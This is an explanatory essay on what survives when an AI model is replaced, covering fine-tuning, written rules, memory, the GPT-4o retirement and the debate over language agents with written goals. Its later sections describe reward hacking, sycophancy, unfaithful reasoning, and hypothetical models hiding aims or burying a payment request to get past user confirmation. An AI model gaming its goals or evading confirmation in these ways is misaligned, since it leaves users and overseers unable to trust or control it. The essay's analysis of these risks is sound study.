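# Keeping safety constraints and memory when an AI model is replaced

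## What a model upgrade replaces and what can be kept outside it

A model upgrade replaces the language model inside a product or an agent with a newer version or another developer's model. (An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks through tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service.) The user may see the same app and conversation history afterwards, but a different model produces the answers. Whatever people trained into the old model is lost unless someone has stored it elsewhere or can recreate it.

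Model upgrades come often. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 nearly eleven weeks after that on 17 November. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported on 24 November that the company was already preparing to retire GPT-5.6, which was then four and a half months old. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta combined for the year up to 18 November.

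Most old models do not stay available, so customers eventually have to replace them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to the model fail, according to its *Model deprecations*. Customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 received their notice on 30 September 2026 and lost the model on 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but customers cannot use them to keep their products running. A company that holds its own copy of a model can put off an upgrade for as long as it likes, but none of the eight releases in TecAdmin's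 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) can be downloaded, and all run only on their developers' or partners' servers.

### The parts of an assistant

A language model runs a very large calculation that takes in a text and computes a probability for each fragment (a short word or part of a longer one) that might come next. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The numbers inside the calculation are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds.

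A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. The developer then trains it further to act as an assistant. Such further training, called fine-tuning, changes a model's weights to give it a skill or behaviour. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a finished assistant with their own examples.

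The context is the text that a model receives for one response: instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes that a program has looked up. Nothing else about the user reaches the model, and producing a response doesn't change its weights. *From context to dreams* (2026), an introduction to agent memory from the software company Red Hat, describes how a surrounding program, often called a harness, makes the model seem to remember. For each request, the harness gathers the conversation history, stored notes and company data into one prompt, sends it to the model, and afterwards writes new notes back to storage.

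Take an imaginary assistant for household finances, which reads bank statements, answers questions about them and can pay bills. The small company behind it rents a language model from a large developer and has added four things:

- The company fine-tuned the model on several hundred sample conversations, so that it has a trained habit of declining to help with fraud, such as forging a payslip to show a landlord.
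- The context always opens with the company's instructions, which include a written rule: never move money without the user's confirmation.
- A database holds a stored fact. The user mentioned in March that the rent is due on the 3rd, and the program saved a note of it.
- A separate, smaller model serves as a checker. It reads every payment that the assistant proposes and approves or blocks it.

The developer now announces that it will retire the model, and the company connects the successor.

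### What happens to each item

The trained habit fares worst. It exists only as a slight adjustment to a great many weights, and there is no passage in them that the company could cut out and paste into the new model. The successor will probably decline to forge a payslip as well, since its developer will have trained it against fraud. It will do so where that developer drew the line, however, and the company's several hundred conversations had no part in that. OpenAI states the commercial side of this plainly: fine-tuned versions shut down on the same schedule as the model beneath them. (OpenAI calls that model the "base model" even where it is already a trained assistant, a looser use of the term than the one above.)

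The usual remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model. When OpenAI withdrew its older GPT-3 models at the start of 2024, it told developers who wanted to keep using fine-tuned versions to fine-tune replacements on newer models. The finance company can do this only if it saved its sample conversations and the model's developer still offers fine-tuning, and neither is certain. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. A company in that position would have to write its fraud policy into the model's instructions instead, or switch to another provider.

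Another option is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The company would put thousands of questions to the old model, save the answers and train the new model to reproduce them. The company would still need a way to train the new model, and it would have to collect the answers while the old one is running.

If the company had run a model on its own machines, it could have put the refusals in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained separately and attached to a larger model. Much of a language model's calculation is multiplication by large tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes the numbers in such a matrix, W. In low-rank adaptation, a common type of adapter, W stays fixed and training produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096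 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

An adapter is a separate file, so an upgrade leaves it untouched, but the company may not be able to use it with the new model. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, BA can't be added to them. If the dimensions match, the file will load, but training fitted B and A to the old W, so adding BA to the new weights may have a different effect, or very little.

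A written rule stays the same, word for word, through a model upgrade if the company using the model controls where the rule is stored. Some of OpenAI's customers had saved their prompts as reusable objects on its servers, so their instructions were outside the model but still depended on OpenAI. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for that service and told them to move the text into their own application code.

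The same text may also reach a new model differently. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how its interface handles the field for developers' top-level instructions and referred developers to a migration guide. Nor can a sentence in the context make or block a payment by itself. It has an effect because training has given the model a tendency to follow instructions, and that tendency is in the weights, which the upgrade replaces. The company keeps the text of its rule, but the new model may apply it more strictly or overlook it in a long conversation.

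For a rule this important, the company can also write the payment function so that it does not run until the user presses a button. The safeguard then depends on the interface rather than on the model following the rule. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, returns an error when a program forces it to use a particular tool. If the company had been getting confirmations by forcing the model to call an "ask the user" tool, it would have to rebuild that step before switching to Fable 5.2.

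The note about the rent belongs to the assistant's external memory: records kept outside the weights and placed in the context when needed. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, distinguishes several forms, among them saved conversations, text files, searchable collections of documents, and facts that a program has extracted from earlier talk. Text files have the advantage that people can read and correct them, and they need not belong to any one model provider. (Some developers keep nearly the whole of an agent in such files, its instructions and character included.)

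A memory of this kind has a writer, the model that turns a history into stored memory, and a reader, the model that later answers from it. Before the upgrade, one model did both jobs. Afterwards, the new model reads an inherited store, which another model wrote, and begins to build its own store as it adds notes. After a few months, the database will hold a mixture of the two.

The fact that the rent is due on the 3rd should easily survive the upgrade. Details the old model left out of its notes are more likely to cause trouble. Suppose the user had said in March that the date applied only until the lease ended in August. If the old model shortened this to "rent due on the 3rd", the new one cannot recover the condition from the note, however capable it is. It would need the original conversation, if the program kept it. AAIF also advises developers to separate instructions that people have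 approved from notes that an agent has made for itself. If the payment rule and the rent note are in one file without labels, a new model has little evidence that the company wrote the rule and the old model wrote the note.

The program must also find the right note among thousands, and it commonly does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about next week's bills can turn up a note about rent even if the two share no words. Usually a separate, smaller model computes the embeddings, and when it does, replacing the main language model doesn't change the search index. If the company also replaces the embedding model, the old and new embeddings are not comparable, so the program has to compute a new one for every note. It can do this only if it has stored the text along with the numbers.

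The remaining part of the example, the checker, is a safety layer, which means any component outside the main model that checks, blocks or corrects what goes in or comes out. Many safety layers are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". Ready-made checkers like the one in the example are also available. Since 30 October 2026, developers who build agents on OpenAI's platform have been able to let a model approve or deny certain tool requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk.

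The upgrade leaves the checker's weights unchanged, but the proposed payments it reviews now come from a different model. The successor might phrase its requests differently or split one large transfer into several small ones, and the checker may have seen few such cases in training. The checker is also a model and will one day need replacing. Any habit trained into it will then be at risk, as the fraud refusals are now.

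### Three meanings of "model-independent"

When developers call a rule, a memory or a safeguard independent of the model, they may be making any of three claims, which require quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the item is stored outside the weights, which anyone can check by finding where it is stored. A stronger claim is that the item works on a new model without retraining. Testing this means connecting the new model and seeing whether it asks for confirmation before paying. The strongest claim is that the item works equally well on the new model, which a handful of successful trials cannot establish. In a hypothetical test, the old model asks for confirmation before 998 of 1,000 payments and the new model before 970. The rule works on the new model without retraining, but the number of unconfirmed payments rises from 2 to 30.

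For the finance assistant the answers come out as follows.

| Item | Stored outside the main model's weights? | Works on the new model without retraining? | Works equally well there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to help with fraud (fine-tuned) | No | No; the new model has only its own developer's training | Depends on how closely the new developer's policy matches the company's |
| Confirmation before payment (written rule) | Yes | Yes, if the program passes the text in the form the new model expects | Depends on how reliably the new model follows instructions |
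| Rent due on the 3rd (stored note) | Yes | Yes, if the search still finds it | Depends on what the old model wrote down and how the new one uses it |
| Payment checker (separate model) | Yes, in weights of its own | Yes, if payment requests keep their format | Depends on whether the new model makes mistakes that the checker can recognise |

An adapter is stored in its own file, outside the main model, but it consists of weights trained for one particular model. Separate storage is therefore weaker evidence that an adapter can be kept through an upgrade than it is for a sentence in a text file.

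Both large developers leave the last column to the customer. OpenAI recommends comparing the old and new models' results on representative requests before switching. Anthropic advises thorough testing well ahead of the retirement date. For users of its chat product, Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests turning on memory, letting the new model search past chats and writing down one's preferences as instructions, but says these measures "can only go so far" in preserving what a particular model was like to talk to. After the shutdown, the finance company can still test whether the new model asks before paying, but it can find out whether the old one asked more often only if it ran the same test beforehand and kept the results.

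## The retirement of GPT-4o and what users expected to keep

GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT between May 2024 and August 2025. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days from its release to its replacement as the default, the longest run of any model since the one ChatGPT launched with. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

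On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. According to OpenAI, it had since used that feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now pick a base tone for ChatGPT, such as "Friendly", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. The company added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use.

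ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% may still be several hundred thousand people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If the percentage is of all users, that total includes many people who could not have picked GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, one of the successors OpenAI pointed to, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

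### Who protested

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, 13% described work that depended on it, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag write for an audience, so these percentages describe the campaign rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

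Many posts objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to mention grief and friendship. Lai concludes that removing the choice helped turn private disappointment into a collective demand, though the data show only a correlation between mentioning lost choice and claiming rights.

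### The notes stayed and the manner changed

ChatGPT attaches saved memories to the user's account, so after the switch GPT-5 could still read the notes about people's jobs, families and projects. Users nonetheless wrote that someone had gone. Lai quotes one who had named their assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Suppose the finance assistant's database holds the note "worries about money, likes reassurance". The old model might open every answer with a few kind sentences, while its successor, given the same note, might write "don't worry" and go straight to the figures. The note records only a fact about the user, and how a model acts on it depends largely on the model's training. An upgrade can therefore preserve everything an assistant knows about someone and still change how it talks to them. OpenAI's tone settings give users some control over how the assistant talks,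 without a choice of model.

Wu's larger study gives some idea of how much the manner mattered. It covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which Wu sorted with the help of GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 30.6% cited the model's style and response quality. Only 11.4% cited personalised support or a shared history, the category that includes memory.

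Users did not lose the assistant's memory when GPT-4o was retired, so their reaction is not evidence that they care little about it. When the companion app Chai limited visible chat history to the most recent 14 days, users objected that they could no longer revisit and resume older conversations. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes that case and also recounts an earlier study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many of those users tried to recreate their companion on another platform, which makes sense only if they thought some part of it could move. Some agent developers go further and hold that an agent's identity lies in its files.

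In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes a theory that would explain both reactions. Under this theory, people who know an artificial agent for a long time form a picture of it from three kinds of information: how they recognise it, what it is usually like, and who it is in relation to them. Tone and habits belong mainly to the second kind, and shared events to the third. After a change, people weigh what has survived against what has gone, and some things count more than others. Ru cites a 2013 robot experiment in which an agent's memory of earlier interaction affected how competent people thought it was, but was not enough for them to firmly judge that it was the same agent in a new body. The theory as a whole is still a conjecture, and Ru describes experiments that could test it.

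### What happened to Replika's users

The closest study of such a change concerns Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. Roughly half of its users consider their relationship with their companion romantic. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play worldwide. Users could still reach their companions, but companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject".

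De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63. People were also posting far more overall, so the share of posts mentioning such problems is a better guide. It rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers found no comparable shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, of which 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

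Forum posts cannot show what each user went through, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. They asked each person to imagine an update that either left the companion the same or made it turn cold and reject attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. The average mourning scores were as follows.

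| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the old version reduced mourning by less than a quarter when the companion had turned cold. It increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. Participants were reacting to a story, and a real loss may feel quite different. Still, the experiment suggests that keeping the old version available reduces the harm of a change but does not undo it.

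Do and colleagues assembled 30 cases from 19 platforms in which a company altered or ended a companion. For 19 of these cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. On several measures, reactions were worse when the change disrupted what people did with their companion more severely, and when the company gave them little help with the transition, such as a data export or continued access. The study measures the language of whole communities, so it cannot show how many people were harmed.

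### Attachment and dependence

These findings support one argument for continuity, that people become attached to an assistant and suffer when it changes. Three other arguments do not depend on attachment. People build their work around predictable behaviour, they have a claim to their own history, and nobody can audit rules that keep changing.

Users' attachment to a model may be part of the problem. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If that is right, some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back were those it served worst. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a company gave in to every such protest, its most engaging models would be the hardest to withdraw, whatever their faults.

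It is still unclear how common real dependence is. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both the risk that a company will discontinue a companion and the lack of a natural endpoint to the relationship as potentially harmful traits. On that view, keeping the same assistant through every upgrade removes the first risk but adds to the second.

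A company can also soften the loss when it retires a model. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss at the end of an immersive AI interaction if they had received a warning. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has yet deliberately designed such endings. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users about two weeks' notice in 2026, after giving many of them none in 2025.

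### Predictable behaviour and preserved faults

The argument from predictability applies even to people with no emotional attachment to their assistant. Some users in Lai's study had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building processes around its output, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". A better model does not help these users much if it breaks a method that worked.

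However, GPT-4o was never entirely stable, and people who asked for it back were asking for one of several models that had carried the name. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Developers also could not freeze the version that ChatGPT's users knew. Wu notes that the last dated version of GPT-4o, which developers can rely on to stay the same, is from November 2024. OpenAI offered developers the later version only under a label that meant "latest", and withdrew it on 17 February 2026.

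At least one version of GPT-4o was plainly faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and it withdrew the update within days. The episode offers support both for and against keeping old versions available. The update spoiled a model that people relied on, and OpenAI could repair the damage only because it still had the earlier version. But if the company had promised to keep every released version available to anyone who liked it, it would have had to go on offering the flattering one, and the users who enjoyed the praise would have kept using it the longest. Preserving a model is useful when the model is good, but companies usually promise to do so before anyone knows whether it is.

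To keep the useful part of continuity while letting the model improve, *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) proposes a personal AI that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences, and whose underlying model is periodically upgraded. Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist who has founded a company to pursue the idea. The AI would learn by asking its user questions and continuing to train on the corrections. Gwern dismisses current memory features as "laughably simplistic Markdown snippets" that record facts such as where someone lives. A correction stored in a note uses up context and may backfire, whereas he hopes that training it into the weights would prevent the same error from recurring.

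This puts the personal part of the assistant in the part that an upgrade replaces. Each new model would have to learn about its user again, presumably from the records that Gwern's logging-oriented design would accumulate. The user would need to safely store far more than a page of preferences. An assistant that shares its user's values may also share the user's blind spots, and faithful upgrades would preserve those too.

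### Ownership of one's history

A user who has spent two years explaining their circumstances to one assistant will hesitate to start again with another, even if the other is better or cheaper. Economists call this lock-in. Wu cites Engels, who argued in 2016 that people who cannot take their data with them lose negotiating power when a service raises its prices or changes its terms. Lai sees the same problem in the GPT-4o protests, where users who believed that their companion could exist only on OpenAI's servers wrote far more about forcing the company to reverse its decision than about moving elsewhere.

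The large developers now make part of the move possible. By March 2026, both Anthropic and Google let users import memory from a rival assistant. The user copies a prepared prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it has stored about them, then pastes the list into Claude or Gemini. Google also accepts an uploaded archive of past chats. OpenAI lets users download their ChatGPT conversations as an archive, and users can ask ChatGPT, like the other assistants, to list what it has stored about them.

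The first route transfers ordinary text, typically a page or two of facts, preferences and instructions. The user can correct it or delete lines before handing it over, but the old model writes it, so the new assistant inherits any gaps, as with the note about the rent. Researchers have begun to measure what is lost when one model answers from another's notes. An archive of conversations contains much more, but the new service still has to find the relevant passage when it needs it. Neither route transfers the weights or the old developer's hidden instructions. Someone who moved from GPT-4o to Claude with a perfect copy of their memories would still have lost GPT-4o itself, which is what most of the protesters were asking for.

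Portability also reduces privacy. Copying a memory does not delete the original, so two companies now hold what the user said about their debts or divorce. A history that is kept through every upgrade also remains after the user's reasons for sharing it are gone. Export is therefore most useful when users can also delete their data and have enough notice to do both. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent, describes the period between the announcement and the closure as users' remaining chance to save information and plan a move.

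### Rules that someone can check

If an assistant's rules are in a text file, an auditor can read them, compare this year's copy with last year's and ask who changed a line. Rules held in a model's weights can't be checked this simply, which is a practical reason to keep them outside the model. *The Alignment Layer*, an essay by a ChatGPT user unhappy with the change to GPT-5, calls for a version of this. It proposes keeping memory, safety rules and personal preferences in a separate layer that works with any company's model, so that an update could not take them away. Where the interests of user and company conflict, the user's would take priority.

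The author has built something of the kind from written instructions and says that Claude, Gemini and GPT sound similar when they follow them, though each keeps some of its habits. The essay contains no measurements, so this is one person's impression. It also does not show whether the models obey the rules equally well, which matters more for safety than whether they sound alike. An auditor would have to test each model to find out.

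The demand that users have the final say is harder to accept for safety rules than for tone. The essay's author describes accidentally tuning a ChatGPT account so closely to themselves that they had to build in a way to break off when the exchanges became too intense. Many people in that state would not do so, and a safety layer that only they controlled would fail when they most needed it. OpenAI instead made the decision itself when it switched sensitive conversations to another model, and users complained that this interrupted conversations they valued. Keeping the rules stable does not settle who may change them, and the interests of a user, a developer and an outside auditor can differ considerably on that question.

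### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

People also mourned a model made by Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, shortly before GPT-5 launched, they held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says the mourners had been easy to dismiss as eccentrics, but within two weeks the funeral looked more like a preview of the backlash to GPT-5.

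That November Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though Anthropic did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and to researchers who want to study old ones, and the possibility, which it considers uncertain, that models have interests of their own.

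Customers normally still lose access to a retired model, but Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers. Because the company preserves the weights, it could one day reopen a retired model to the public or let researchers compare it with its successors, neither of which would be possible with saved conversations alone.

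## Agents whose goals are written down as text

Preserving a retired model's weights keeps everything that training put into them, but it helps only people who can still run that model. A designer can instead keep an agent's goals outside the weights from the start, in a file of ordinary sentences that any language model can read. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a detailed case for this design in their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their question was how likely people are to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. But if a text file really does hold an agent's goals, those goals should survive a change of model, so their argument bears on product upgrades too.

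### How a language agent works

A language agent, as the term is used here, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps one or more text files between calls. Some sentences in these files serve as the agent's beliefs, others as its goals, plans or observations. The argument does not depend on the agent truly believing or wanting anything, as long as it behaves as though it does.

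The program determines whether each sentence serves as a belief, a goal or a plan. It prompts the model to summarize a description of the agent's surroundings and stores the summary with the agent's beliefs. It then puts the relevant beliefs and goals into the context, prompts the model for a plan and stores the plan too. The agent acts on the plan, and the model can revise it when something unexpected happens.

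The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model. Each resident began with a short written backstory covering their job, relationships and goals. The program added each resident's experiences to a growing list, and the model rated their importance, drew general conclusions from them and planned the next day. A resident called Sam Moore woke up one morning with the goal of running in a local election. The goal was stored as text, and the model used it to generate a day of asking people to vote for him. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

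The finance assistant's payment rule works the same way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such sentences "side constraints" and give "Do not harm humans" as an example.

### Goals that people can state, read and edit

The case for language agents rests on a comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. The developer must express the goal as a formula, and the formula often rewards the wrong thing. One team wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The robot learned to flip the red brick upside down. In a boat-racing game, another system earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets endlessly, instead of finishing the race.

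The developer of a language agent writes its goal as text, such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos". A capable language model can distinguish stacking a brick from turning it over.

Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. They trained another system to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. Its training did not show whether colour or shape mattered, because the target had always been both yellow and a diagonal line. The developer of a language agent can tell it which one matters.

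This works for ambiguities that the developer notices. It also depends on the model's common sense, which developers shape partly with rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a system, trained to win human approval, that held its robot arm between a camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. They also cite evidence that language models trained on human approval tend to tell people what they want to hear. GPT-4o did this in April 2025. The person building an agent with a written goal therefore doesn't have to design a reward, but whoever trained the model still had to design one.

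The remaining advantage is that people can read and change the agent's goal and current plan, because both are stored as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the model's own calculations stay as opaque as before. They compare this to dealing with other people, whose reasons we can usually understand even though nobody can read their neurons.

The comparison assumes that the written reasons are the real ones. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent would not receive slanted prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply seems weak because any real memory file will contain many of its user's opinions, which can also slant a prompt.

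Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much language agents would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, starting from probabilities that Carlsmith published in 2021. Assuming that someone builds AGI, Carlsmith gave a 0.4 chance that systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than ones that do. If so, he gave a 0.65 chance that some systems meet inputs that trigger power-seeking, a 0.4 chance that this permanently disempowers humanity, and a 0.95 chance that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third figures tenfold and halve the second, the result is 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. Under more cautious assumptions, they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, and the result is about 1.9%.

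The paper's headline claim is a roughly tenfold reduction in risk, but its two calculations give reductions of 200-fold and about fivefold. The inputs are judgements, and the authors agreed in online discussion that their claims about safety would need empirical tests.

### Objections about the model that reads the file

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, readers focused on how written goals lead to actions. One pointed out that a sentence in a file may not have the effect its wording suggests. For example, someone could change the code of BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a list of tasks, so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when retrieving it. The stored task "do not write a poem" would then make the agent write one.

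The authors answered that they need only a weaker claim, which is that people can work out from any particular agent's design how its stored text relates to what it does. That is plausible for the program's code, which people can read, but the relation also depends on the language model's weights, which people cannot read and which an upgrade replaces.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed aims of its own. If someone asked an agent built on it to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that looks like a party plan but secretly serves those aims. They think this unlikely because the model does not know that its answers control an agent. It handles one request at a time, and its weights do not change between requests. To pursue a scheme over several days, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could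 read them.

A reader replied that a capable model could work out its situation, since a context full of earlier attempts at a problem, each with the reason it failed, is good evidence of a program running in a loop. The model also wouldn't need to leave notes if the same circumstances led it to the same scheme every time. The argument about awareness has grown stronger since 2023, as developers now routinely describe an agent's tools to the model, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on coding, computer use and browser use. Agent builders can no longer rely on a model's ignorance of its situation to keep hidden aims harmless, though none of this is evidence that a model has such aims.

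The same reader expected developers to train the underlying models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. This method helped produce Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. An agent trained this way might make equally unfamiliar plans, and its notes might drift away from ordinary English if a private shorthand earned more reward.

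One paper suggests that developers keep using a model like GPT-4 for the agent's reasoning and give the agent a longer memory and better tools. It also suggests having GPT-4 grade a newer model's plans, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of its model agree. Ten copies are likely to share the same faults, so a separate checker seems the better safeguard. Few companies can keep an old model when developers retire models within months. The paper's point that the weights stay fixed while an agent runs doesn't apply during an upgrade, when all of them change at once.

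Any constraint outside the model faces a broader objection. A system that is very good at reaching its aims may treat a rule as an obstacle and look for a way to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. For example, the finance assistant must get confirmation before it moves money. To get a payment through, it could put the request at the end of a long message that most users would approve without reading.

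Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not answer the objection in this form. Their closest reply is that a language agent writes down its plan before acting, which gives people or another model a chance to stop it. This safeguard works only if the written plan includes everything that matters. The objection is strongest against a model that has aims beyond those in the file, since a model without such aims has little reason to work around its instructions.

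A readable goal is also easy for the wrong person to change. Yum argued that making AI easier to align also makes it easier to misuse, and Kirk-Giannini later replied that the original claim concerned only humans losing control of an AGI. Goldstein has since criticized relying on alignment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list several challenges to its viability, including that AI systems may form goals that conflict with human goals.

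### A goal that meets new concepts

Another reader on the Alignment Forum asked what happens when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs. The authors replied that new concepts appear slowly, so developers would have time to update the model. Their design therefore relies on model upgrades, and each upgraded model may interpret an existing goal using new concepts.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an extreme case in which a language agent runs a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with people, and comes across an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. The agent's goal is to extract minerals, and whoever wrote that goal did not know these creatures existed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the agent might keep mining, but add that a human might do the same and that the agent would probably still explain its choice in readable sentences.

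De Blanc (2011) named the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology, in his sense, is an agent's model of the states its environment can be in and how they change. A utility function assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its ontology, its utility function may no longer apply to anything.

An agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its designers then give it a quantum model of the world, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the agent still has its goal but cannot tell which states of the new model satisfy it.

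A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and an agent might tamper with its sensors. For the finance assistant, the corresponding goal would be "a confirmation appears in the log", which a forged entry would satisfy.

De Blanc's own solution is to look for a mapping φ that takes each state of the new ontology, O₁, to a state of the old one, O₀, or to several old states with a probability for each. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the utilities of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. De Blanc writes this as U∘φ, where U is the original utility function.

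A good mapping should let the agent use either ontology in place of the other. To test a mapping, the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for the mappings that minimize the total.

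### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program found several solutions that no small adjustment would improve, and the best of ten runs gave the mapping below. Each column divides one new cell among the old ones.

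| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
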